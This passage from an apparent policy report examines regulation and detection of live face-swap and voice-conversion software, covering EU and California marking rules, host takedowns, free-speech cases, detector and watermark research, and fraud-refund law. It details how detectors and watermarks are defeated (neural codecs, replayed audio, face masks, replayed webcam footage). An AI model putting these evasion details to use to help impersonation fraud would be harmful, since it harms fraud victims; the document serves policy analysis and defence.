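The second draft dropped this measure. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, urged the drafters to restore it. It argued that without marks in the model, closed commercial systems would be detectable, while individuals using open weights informally would have no obligation at any point in the chain. In its view, people who set out to spread disinformation operate in that gap.

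Developers in the open-source community had objected that marks in weights are technically difficult and limited in effect. WITNESS accepted that current marks do not fully survive aggressive fine-tuning (further training on new data) or the merging of several models, but argued that even imperfect marks add friction. It proposed that those who release a base model mark it during training, that those who fine-tune it preserve the mark where feasible, and that hosting sites make sure the models they distribute keep a mark or gain one.

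WITNESS slightly overstates the gap, because anyone who puts a complete open-source program on the EU market must mark its output whatever the Code says about models. The gap is real when a user assembles a converter from a bare model and a few libraries, since point 24 exempts the suppliers and the user is exempt for private use. The second draft was also lenient about removing marks, since it required the terms of closed systems to prohibit removal but let developers of open-source systems only alert users in the documentation.

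The feasibility objection is especially strong for live face swaps. InsightFace's model draws each face at 128 × 128 pixels:

128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels

1,920 × 1,080 = 2,073,600 pixels

A watermark built into the model's weights would have to fit into an image with less than 1% of the pixels in a full high-definition frame. It would then have to survive enlargement, blending into the original picture, a second network that redraws the face to sharpen it (if the user turns this on), and compression by the call program. A watermark that the program adds to the finished frame avoids most of these steps, so it is likely to work better for live video, though it is easier to leave out.

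### California's rules for makers and hosts

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, requires makers of generative AI to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The disclosure must identify the system and give the date, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The duty began on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it from January.

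The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. This threshold almost certainly excluded the three projects, and it would have been hard to apply to them anyway, because nobody counts the monthly users of a program that runs on people's own computers. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which removed the threshold immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state.

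A face-swap program that generates new faces seems to fit the definition, and the word "codes" could conceivably cover each of Deep-Live-Cam's 85 contributors. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for a maker, so a month without the disclosure could cost a maker $150,000. Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general, can sue.

The licensing rules fit open source badly. Under SB 942, a maker who licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Morgan Lewis reported in August that the SB 1000 bill would shorten this to 72 hours. Either deadline makes sense for a company with a list of business customers, but an open-source licence goes to everyone who downloads the code. The GPL and AGPL are also expressly irrevocable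 as long as the user follows their conditions, which do not include keeping a watermark.

A maintainer who discovers an unmarked fork therefore has no obvious way to obey. Switching to a licence that requires the mark would help with future versions, but many programmers would no longer call the software open source, and people could keep using the old version under the old terms.

The rule for hosts may matter more. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the code or weights of a generative AI system must not knowingly offer one that fails to place the required disclosures. The rule covers GitHub, and also Hugging Face, where Deep-Live-Cam's users download the models. While the million-user threshold existed, a host could argue that small projects had no disclosures to place, but the threshold's removal appears to end that argument.

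The word "knowingly" means that a host need not inspect every project, so the rule will probably work through complaints. A host that learns of an unmarked program can ask the maintainers to add a mark or take it down. Forks complicate this, because each is a separate copy. If every fork of Deep-Live-Cam lacked a mark, the host knew it, and a court counted each as a violation, the penalty would be:

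14,329 × $5,000 ≈ $71.6 million

A court would be unlikely to go that far, and the daily multiplication does not apply to hosts. But the figure gives a host a reason to remove a whole family of copies without checking which ones carry the mark. A host might also resist by invoking section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what others post.

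### What hosts already remove

GitHub's own rules forbid unlawful content and, since 2024, projects designed for, or promoting, the use of synthetic media to make non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. A general face-swap program can stay because it has other uses, so the policy depends on purpose and promotion, much like the liability tests for vendors. GitHub could easily remove a project whose main page advertised impersonating police officers. Deep-Live-Cam's page suggested surprising strangers on Omegle, a video chat site, which is deceptive but closer to a prank than to fraud.

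Hosts have removed tools that had one obvious use. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, after the app's creator had withdrawn it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, stopped hosting models of real people under pressure from payment companies. The NO FAKES bill draws a similar distinction between a general tool and a model of one identifiable person.

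Hosts have also removed software by mistake. In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American record industry complained that it broke copy protection. Journalists and archivists also used the program. A few weeks later GitHub concluded that the complaint did not justify removal, restored the program, and promised to review such claims more carefully. If California's rule produces a stream of complaints about missing marks, hosts will make similar mistakes, and the volunteers who maintain the software may not have the time or money to respond.

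### Code as speech

American developers can also argue that a ban on publishing code violates the First Amendment. The argument comes from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

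*Junger v. Daley* (2000) set a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government can regulate code more easily than an essay because code also makes computers do things. Such a regulation must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

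*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed how much regulation this allows. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order forbidding the magazine to post it or knowingly link to it, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

A requirement that conversion software mark its output would probably survive under *Corley*, because it regulates what the program does, serves the substantial interest of preventing fraud, and leaves developers free to publish every idea in the code. A flat ban on publishing face-swap code would be much more vulnerable, since it would cover a researcher's article that included the code, and a law against fraudulent use would restrict far less speech. The speech argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because a programmer can learn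 a method by reading code but can learn almost nothing by reading a file of millions of learned numbers.

The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so none of these cases would prevent GitHub from removing a project under its own policy.

### Does restriction still work once copies exist?

The history of Roop supports the view that a developer's restrictions do not stop open-source conversion software from spreading. In the summer of 2023, a developer with access to the code added a problematic video to the documentation, where it went unnoticed for two weeks. Roop's creator then ended the project, writing that he had no interest in overseeing software with such ethical issues. Few restrictions go further than ending a project, yet Deep-Live-Cam, built on his code, appeared on GitHub that September and became one of the most popular projects on the site.

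Copies also exist outside GitHub. SourceForge, another hosting site, has pages for the face-swap programs *Deep-Live-Cam* and *DeepFaceLive*, and a server at the University of California, Los Angeles holds a copy of RVC's library. DeepFaceLive came as a stand-alone folder that needed only video drivers installed, so a copy saved in 2024 may work on a suitable computer for years. A lack of updates does not seem to put people off. RVC had 28,260 stars in March 2025, four months after its most recent update at the time, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*, and has gained more than 10,000 since.

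But the number of forks exaggerates how many real alternatives there are, because a fork can be a copy that its owner never changed or opened again. One copy of Applio on GitHub has no stars, and one copy of Roop has four. Two copies are too few to show a pattern, but they are consistent with the expectation that nearly everyone goes to the best-known version. Development is concentrated too, with two people making 378 of the 548 changes (69%) recorded in Deep-Live-Cam.

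People will also pay for convenience. Deep-Live-Cam's developers warn that manual installation takes technical skill and steer beginners to the ready-built version. Haotian would have had fewer customers if the free code were as easy to use as the futility argument requires. The program also needs maintenance, because the graphics drivers and software libraries it depends on keep changing. Deep-Live-Cam's contributors made 138 changes in the past year.

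The trial judge in the DVD case, Lewis Kaplan, had to address the argument that an order would be futile, because hundreds of websites were already offering the program. He granted the order anyway, reasoning that refusing it would reward defendants for spreading forbidden software as fast as possible.

The effect of rules for hosts and official releases seems to depend on the user. The fraudster in case A may belong to a group that can keep an old copy running or pay someone to do it, so removing a project from GitHub would hinder the group little. The streamer in case C will probably use whatever version appears first in a search, with its default settings. The rules can therefore put marks on much casual use, but they cannot stop organised fraud.

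The size of each group is unknown. GitHub stars do not measure use, and a program that runs offline sends no usage data. GitHub counts how often people copy a project's code but normally shows those counts only to the project's maintainers. Publishing the counts for the weeks before and after a removal, for both the project and its surviving forks, would show whether users moved to another copy or gave up.

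## Detecting conversion while the call is under way

Anyone can remove the marking from open-source conversion software, so people on a call need other ways to tell whether a face or voice is real. Laws on live conversion rely on four techniques. Passive detectors look for traces that the software leaves in the picture or sound. Challenges make the caller do something the software handles badly. Watermarks are hidden signals that the software adds to its output. Signed video carries cryptographic proof that it came from a real camera.

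| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Who must cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive detector | Picture or sound from the call | A score for how likely conversion is | The call service or the recipient's device |
| Challenge | A random request and the caller's response | Whether the caller did it, and how badly the picture or sound broke up | The caller and whoever makes the request |
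| Watermark | Output of the conversion software | Whether a known mark is present | The software's maker, a user who leaves the mark in place, and whoever runs the matching detector |
| Signed video | Frames from a physical camera | A valid or invalid signature | The makers of the camera, the operating system and the call program |

Passive detectors need nothing from the caller or the caller's equipment, so they are the obvious choice against the fraudster in case A. On an end-to-end encrypted call, they can only run on a participant's device, because even the call service cannot access the content.

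### Passive detectors on phone and video calls

A detector gives each clip a score, and its operator sets the threshold score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine callers. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

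The best speech detectors do well on clean recordings, even from sources they were not trained on. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports an average equal error rate of 2.14% on eight such test sets. Phone audio is harder because networks compress it and discard high frequencies. *SENTRY* (2026), a detector for live audio, had an equal error rate of 1.25% on wideband recordings and 5.05% on speech sent through a simulated landline, though the two tests also used different speakers and fakes.

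In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the network by passing the same 4,000 clips through six codecs (programs that compress speech for transmission) used in mobile and internet calls. Even with no lost data, the equal error rate of three standard detectors rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Retraining the detectors on compressed audio removed nearly all of this increase, so the errors caused by ordinary phone compression look fixable.

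*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test by Microsoft researchers. They had 80 people improvise phone calls with call-centre agents, some as honest customers and some as fraudsters using synthetic voices. The calls produced 2,263 segments, 1,120 of them fake, and the researchers used none of these for training. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine segments, their preferred detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone, but only 76.3% of those played to it through a loudspeaker. The fakes came from text-to-speech programs, so the results might differ for live voice conversion.

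Re-recorded speech can defeat a detector that has not trained on it. In *EchoFake* (2025), which includes replayed speech, three existing detectors averaged an equal error rate of 48%, close to guessing. Independent figures for phone audio are scarce. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector, the public ranking run by Podonos has phone versions of its 4,524 test clips, but nobody had published results on them by November.

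For faces, detection depends heavily on which program made the fake. Haotian AI uses the face-swapping model InSwapper-128, according to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026). In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a well-known detector trained on older fakes had an AUC of 0.71 on InSwapper's output. Another detector, tested on still images in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), scored 0.49. Compressing the images made some detectors less accurate, while others treated the compression itself as a sign of fakery. That would be a serious fault on a video call, where everyone's image is compressed.

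Few researchers have tested detectors on live calls. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 389 papers on detection methods published from 2017 to 2025 and found that none mainly addressed real-time use, nor did any of 13 widely cited benchmarks. Raza's search covered computer-security conferences thinly, and some of the work on live calls appears there, so the true number of papers is probably above zero.

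A detector on a live call also has to keep making decisions. Chinchmalatpure, Chinchmalatpure and Chavan (2026), in *Defense Against Synthetic Speech*, propose checking for RVC's converted voices one second at a time. A ten-minute call has 600 such windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8%

Errors on the same speaker tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a service could not warn people every time one window looked suspicious. Chinchmalatpure and colleagues suggest averaging scores over several seconds or waiting for several suspicious windows, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

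Live calls offer one clue that recordings lack. The target's call program has access to what the caller sees on screen, so it can estimate where the face in the video is looking and compare that with how people look at each other in conversation. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) presents a detector based on this idea for two-person calls.

### Challenges that expose the software

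*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed adapting the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots to calls. A recorded message asks a suspicious caller to perform a random task, and a small detector examines only the response. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) added checks on the caller's identity and on whether the caller had done the task, since a fraudster might otherwise stay silent.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, tested 20 spoken challenges with 100 people. They recorded the responses, then used voice conversion to turn them into 1.6 million imitations of other participants. They scored each clip with a formula in which a higher result means worse speech:

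degradation = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if the speaker performed the task and 0 if not. W is the share of the words' information lost when a program transcribes the clip, and R is a computer's rating of sound quality out of 5. If a genuine caller whispers as asked, with C = 1, W = 0.2 and R = 4, the score is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.13. If a converter turns the whisper into garbled ordinary speech, with C = 0, W = 0.6 and R = 3, the score is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

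On ordinary speech this method barely beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.56. The ten best challenges raised it to 0.887. Cupping a hand over the mouth (0.97) and talking over instrumental music (0.98) worked especially well, while clapping (0.51) and reading slowly (0.55) were almost useless. Challenges also go out of date. Six of the nine that an earlier study used against an older converter failed against the newer FreeVC.

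Under this formula, challenges are risky for disabled callers. A person who cannot whisper on request gets C = 0, and W is also high if the program transcribes their speech poorly. Their score could easily match a fake's. Even the volunteers often failed. Human checkers accepted only 43% of the attempts to speak while holding the nose.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal*, the six-person experiment with live face swaps, used gestures instead of speech. The full system missed two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. Its detector had not been trained on either face-swap program. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 when the experimenters averaged its scores over several gestures. The sample is too small to estimate either error rate precisely, and genuine users would probably not tolerate one rejection in nine.

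Covering the face with a hand, a popular test, made detection worse against one of the programs, FaceFusion. The AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because FaceFusion has a mask that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. A law that prescribed particular gestures would therefore help fraudsters, who could adapt their software to those gestures.

### Watermarks in live speech

A watermark on a call has to survive any changes the network and the call program make to the sound. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), no speech watermark tested withstood every kind of change. Noise removers and codecs that rebuild speech with a neural network were especially damaging, even when the result still sounded good. A call program could therefore erase the mark unintentionally while cleaning up the sound.

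*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) compares two ways of adding a mark to audio. The first alters the finished sound wave. Detectors find this mark almost perfectly in untouched audio, and it survives codecs that preserve the wave closely, but repeated passes through low-bitrate neural codecs remove most of it, and changing the pitch removes all of it. The second hides the mark in the codes from which some programs generate speech. This mark survives neural codecs and pitch changes, but not cropping or tiny shifts in timing, which may be a problem on calls because detection can start at any moment.

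Newer methods may narrow the gap. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) trained a watermark on distorted audio and report that it survives neural codecs and noise removal better than earlier ones. None of these tests covers live video. Finding a mark is still strong evidence that software altered the voice, but, as with the EU's compulsory marks, failing to find one is little evidence that the voice is unaltered.

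### Signed video and virtual cameras

Video can also be signed to show that it is genuine. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). For a live call, a secure chip in the camera or computer would calculate a short digital fingerprint of each segment of video, add the time, and sign both with a secret key. The recipient's program would check the signature with the matching public key. A face swap fed through a virtual camera would have no valid signature.

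Compression also breaks the signature by changing the data. The camera would have to sign the compressed video, or the call program would have to check the original signature and then sign its own output. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) cites a system that combines C2PA with a security chip for live streams, so the idea is workable. Romero-Moreno wants the law to require C2PA as one of several defences. But Pellicano, of the law firm Reed Smith, notes that adoption is uneven, and until most webcams sign their video, a missing signature will not prove that the video was converted.

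Signed video would help against FaceStealer, whose operators play back genuine webcam footage that a deepfake detector should accept as real. The signed timestamp would show that the footage was weeks old. Signing would not stop someone from pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows a face swap, because a real camera would have filmed the picture and the signature would be valid.

Looking for the virtual camera itself takes fewer resources. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues wrote a web page that requests changes to the camera's resolution and frame rate, then measures the response. A physical camera usually needs a moment to adjust, while a virtual one often changes almost instantly or only appears to change. They trained and tested the method on 32,812 sessions from identity checks.

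| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The researchers consider the first setting usable as one of several defences, which seems fair. Their results improved with a larger training set. But even a perfect detector would show only that the video had passed through software, as it does for the many honest streamers who use virtual cameras.

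### How well people do

People are unreliable at detecting fake voices. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies put their accuracy between 60% and 80%, though one found 42%. Results also depend on what listeners are asked. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

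In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short clips of the openings of typical scam calls, half read by humans and half by text-to-speech software. The listeners classified only 37.5% correctly. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the software reproduced. The study was very small and used generic voices, not those of people the listeners knew.

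Video helps somewhat with detection. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly classified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judging whether a speaker was the named person were right 81% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes.

All of these experiments used recorded clips and told participants to make a judgement. The employee in case A is thinking about the payment and has no reason to expect a test, but she knows her manager and can ask questions. It is hard to say whether she is more or less likely than the participants to notice a fake. Even if she becomes suspicious, she may still make the payment. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people often complied with phone scams despite being suspicious.

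Mittal and colleagues tested whether software helps people judge recorded responses to their challenges. People were right 72.6% of the time alone and 79.4% when they saw the software's result. Using the software's result whenever people were unsure raised this to 84.5%, but the software alone reached 87.7%. Seeing its result led people to correct many mistakes, but also to abandon some correct answers. There may be good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as having someone to hear an explanation, but doing so lowered accuracy on this task.

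### When 1 call in 100,000 is converted

A detector that sounds accurate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 call in 100,000 uses conversion, and a detector catches 95% of those calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10 million calls:

Converted calls flagged: 100 × 95% = 95

Genuine calls flagged: 9,999,900 × 1% ≈ 99,999

Share of flags that are right: 95 / 100,094 ≈ 1 in 1,050

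Automatic blocking would cut off about 1,050 honest callers for every converted call it stopped. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to catch 95% of converted calls while wrongly flagging no more than about 1 genuine call in 105,000. Microsoft's best results at a 1% false-alarm rate fall far short of that.

A more practical second check is to ring each flagged caller back on a known number. At two minutes per caller, that would take about 3,300 hours, or 35 hours for each converted call found. The work is much less if a company runs the detector only on calls asking to change payment details, and 1 in 500 of those is converted. In 10,000 such calls, the detector would flag 19 of the 20 converted calls and about 100 genuine ones. Roughly one flag in six would be right, and ringing back would take about 12 minutes for each converted call found. These rates are assumptions,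 but the same detector is clearly far more useful where fraud is concentrated.

### AI processing and impersonation

Cases B and D show that some converted calls are not frauds, although the arithmetic so far has treated them all as such. The disabled speaker's voice comes from a machine, so even a detector that works perfectly will flag them on almost every call. Blocking flagged calls would therefore cut them off from the phone.

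Suppose that out of 10 million calls, 10,000 use accent conversion, live translation or an assistive voice for honest reasons, and 100 use voice conversion to impersonate someone. A detector that identified every converted voice without error would flag all 10,100 calls, and only about 1% of them would be fraudulent.

| On the call | Has AI altered it? | Is someone impersonating another person? |
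| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise removal or a beauty filter | Yes | No |
| Accent conversion (case B) | Yes | No |
| Assistive voice (case D) | Yes | No |
| False manager (case A) | Yes | Yes |
| Replayed FaceStealer footage | No | Yes |
| A skilled mimic without software | No | Yes |

Existing detectors often mistake genuine speech for fake speech when AI software has processed it. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) ran a widely used fake-speech detector on 31 datasets in *AUDDT*. It flagged 82% of genuine recordings as fake after AI software had removed noise from them. Some of that software is more powerful than the noise removal in a typical call program, so the rate on ordinary calls may be lower.

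Neural codecs cause similar problems. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven of them. One detector's equal error rate rose from 1.01% to 51.2%. It had learned to treat codec traces as evidence of fakery, so it also flagged genuine speech that a codec had compressed. The researchers' training method cut the average error under these codecs from 28.67% to 12.77%, which is still too high for routine use. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, likewise found that two common codecs at low bitrates mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize.

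The evidence on accents is mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested a detector that classified 96% of one accented collection correctly but only 26% of a Japanese one. Just two of the speech deepfake datasets explicitly cover different accents. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews research in which detectors performed unequally by accent and language, and wrongly flagged men more often than women. In *SCDF* (2025), language affected how well detectors caught fakes but made no significant difference on genuine speech. A detector needs testing on accented callers before anyone can assume that it treats them fairly or unfairly.

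Detecting impersonation requires knowing who the caller claims to be and having something to check that claim against. Raza calls for detectors that compare the caller's voice with samples from that person. A very good conversion may pass this check, and the company has to store voice samples to run it, so calling the person at a known number is often simpler.

### What a duty to detect could demand

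A law could reasonably require automated checks on calls where someone using a false identity could move money or open an account. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) similarly recommends scans at important checkpoints, with a person verifying anything the software flags. A flag should lead to a call-back or a second approval, not an automatic refusal. If a service asks callers to complete challenges, it should vary them and offer an alternative to anyone who cannot complete them.

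The law could also require companies to test detectors on their own phone or video channel, with the threshold they use in practice. Zhu and colleagues point out that the equal error rate overstates a detector's accuracy, because researchers set the threshold after seeing the test data. Companies should report missed fakes and false alarms separately, including false alarms for accented speakers, users of assistive voices and people with noise removal turned on. They should repeat the tests when new conversion software comes out.

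It would be unreasonable to require a service to catch every converted call, or to scan all calls and block whatever it flags. Pellicano reports that a UK House of Commons Library briefing describes a 100% detection rate for AI-generated content as unrealistic in the near term. A fixed target such as 95% would be hard to enforce until there is an agreed test for live calls.

A duty should also forbid services from telling users that a caller is genuine just because the detector found nothing. Otherwise, a replayed FaceStealer video could receive a green tick, and the employee in case A might trust that tick more than her own doubts.

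## Duties on platforms, call services and banks

Streaming platforms, call services, phone companies and banks are easier to find than a caller using a converted face or voice, but their legal duties differ widely. Platforms must remove illegal content they know about, while call services have few duties. In some countries, banks must refund customers deceived by fraudsters, even if no one can show that the face or voice was fake.

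### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that publishing such images, including deepfakes, is now a federal crime in certain circumstances, and that platforms must remove them on request. The FTC enforces the removal duty, which began on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). A platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* lists penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and encourages platforms to share digital fingerprints of the images so that other sites can block them.

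None of the four test cases involves intimate images, but the streamer in case C could have performed naked while wearing the celebrity's face. The Act takes its definition of a visual depiction from an older statute that includes transmitted images "whether or not stored in a permanent format", so a live stream should qualify. But even if the celebrity complained in the first minute, the platform could let a 90-minute stream run to the end and still have more than 46 hours left to comply. The Act is more useful against the replay, but less so against clips that viewers cut from it, because a shortened clip is not an identical copy and the celebrity may have to report each one.

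The removal duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for content from users. The law firm ZwillGen lists internet access and email providers among the exclusions and notes that end-to-end encrypted services are not exempt. The FTC's examples of covered services include messaging and video sharing, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. It is unclear whether a video-meeting service is covered. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the FTC has not defined the outer limits, and the test applies to each service, not to the whole company.

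That question matters only for recordings and images that a meeting service stores, because a finished call leaves nothing to remove.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, including fraud and infringements of likeness rights. Services that only transmit information are generally not liable for that information if they do not choose the recipients or change the content. The Act's recitals list internet calls among these services. Hosting services, which store content for users, must let people report illegal content, and can become liable if they know about it and do not act promptly. Online platforms, which also show content to the public, must prioritise reports from approved specialist organisations.

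In case C the celebrity can report the stream while it is running, and the platform can cut it off. The Act sets no deadline in hours, so the result depends on how quickly a moderator reviews the report. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also reduce the risks their services create. One measure the Act lists is prominently marking deepfakes, which a platform can do on the page around the video without the streamer's cooperation. But the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so no platform has to check every stream.

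In case A, a report will come too late to save the money, but the meeting service can close the fraudster's account, which may protect the next target. A meeting service that offered face conversion itself would be changing what it transmits and might lose its protection from liability.

The AI Act does not fill the gap, because a service that only transmits other people's content is not a deployer. The European Commission strongly encourages, but does not require, such services to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI-made content. A call program that erases a watermark while cleaning up the sound therefore does not breach Article 50. The Commission also says that labelling someone else's deep fake does not make a service a deployer, so a platform can add a warning without taking on the streamer's duties.

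### What call services must do

Neither US nor EU law currently requires a video-call service to check whether software has changed a participant's face or voice. Caller-ID authentication in the US checks only the phone number, and a meeting between two online accounts doesn't use one.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would go further. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026) in April, requires electronic communications services to take appropriate measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud aimed at inducing a payment. Its definition appears to include video meetings as well as phone calls. The duty protects anyone who uses payment services, including companies, so it covers the false manager in case A.

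The recitals exclude "generalised and indiscriminate monitoring" of the content of communications, so a meeting service could not simply run a deepfake detector on every conversation. It could use other signals, such as the use of a virtual camera, a new account whose display name matches an executive's, or several complaints about the same user.

Scanning raises legal problems in the United States too. Federal wiretap law restricts random monitoring by companies that carry voice calls for the public. Some states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call, and Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Even a detector that stores nothing can reveal private information. In case D, the service could infer from a synthetic-voice flag that the speaker probably has a disability.

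Checking calls for scams on the user's own device reduces the privacy risks. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones checks calls for patterns typical of scams, such as a supposed bank employee urging a customer to move money. Users have to turn it on, and the phone beeps to alert the other person. Google says the phone neither stores the audio nor sends it to the company. The feature does not have to decide whether a voice is real, so it suits scams that use live voice conversion. But it covers phone calls, not meetings on a laptop, and an urgent payment request from someone posing as a manager can sound like ordinary business.

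Microsoft Teams and Zoom rely more on accounts. Teams labels people who join without signing in as unverified, and both services let organisers hold outsiders in a waiting area or admit only signed-in users. In case A, a label showing that the "manager" has joined from outside the company might be the most useful warning. The waiting area doesn't help if the fraudster organised the meeting, because he decides whom to admit. None of these controls works if he has taken over the manager's real account, as the FaceStealer hackers did with their victims' accounts. Other companies sell deepfake detectors as add-ons for meetings.

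### Injected video in identity checks

Rules on remote identity checks address injected video more directly. When someone opens an account online, the service typically compares live video of their face with the photo on an identity document. A fraudster can use a virtual camera to inject a face swap into this check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 digital identity guidelines call for controls against injected and forged media. The guidelines are meant for federal agencies, though private companies can adopt them. In Europe, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 describes how to test defences against injected biometric data. It binds a company only if a law or contract requires compliance.

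An identity service can apply strict rules because it controls the session. It can require customers to use its own app and send doubtful cases to a branch or a human reviewer. It will need those alternatives because tests for virtual cameras also reject some genuine users. A meeting service that refused virtual cameras would cut off honest users who have no other way to join.

These checks help indirectly in case A because the fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and the checks make it harder to open one with a stolen identity. They do not stop a money mule, someone who opens an account with their own name and face and lets criminals use it.

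### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Under payment law, liability for a fraudulent transfer has traditionally depended on who ordered it. If a fraudster steals a customer's login details and sends the money himself, the payment is unauthorised and the bank usually has to refund it. If he persuades the customer to send it, this is authorised push payment fraud, and the customer has usually borne the loss. A caller using a cloned voice could therefore leave the bank liable by obtaining a security code and using it to send the money, or the customer liable by asking for a transfer.

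EU law strongly protects customers against unauthorised payments. In *Payment services* (2026), a Polish bank customer had entered her login details on a fake website, and a fraudster took about €700. The EU Court of Justice held that the bank had to refund her immediately even if it considered her grossly negligent, though it could later try to recover the money from her. The new regulation would weaken this rule, because the Council of the EU's text lets a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before paying.

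The employee in case A ordered the transfer herself, so this protection would not help her employer. The result is similar under US law, where consumers' federal refund rights cover unauthorised transfers, and a company normally bears the loss when an employee authorised to make payments orders a wire transfer.

### The UK reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. It applies if someone deceived the customer about who would receive the money or what it was for, and the method of deception does not matter.

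The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it equally split the cost of refunds of up to £85,000 (Payment Expert, 2025). The regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund unless the customer is vulnerable. They can also refuse to refund someone who took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. The rule does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency transactions.

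Suppose a fraudster speaking in a grandson's voice persuades a woman to transfer £20,000 to another UK bank, and her bank makes the full £100 deduction:

Refund: £20,000 − £100 = £19,900

Cost to each bank: £19,900 ÷ 2 = £9,950

If she sent £120,000, the banks would have to refund no more than £85,000 and she could lose £35,000.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 301,500 claims within scope in the rule's first 18 months. Firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in those cases. When payments outside the rule are included, the share falls to 65% of all confirmed losses to this kind of fraud, up from 54% before the rule, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

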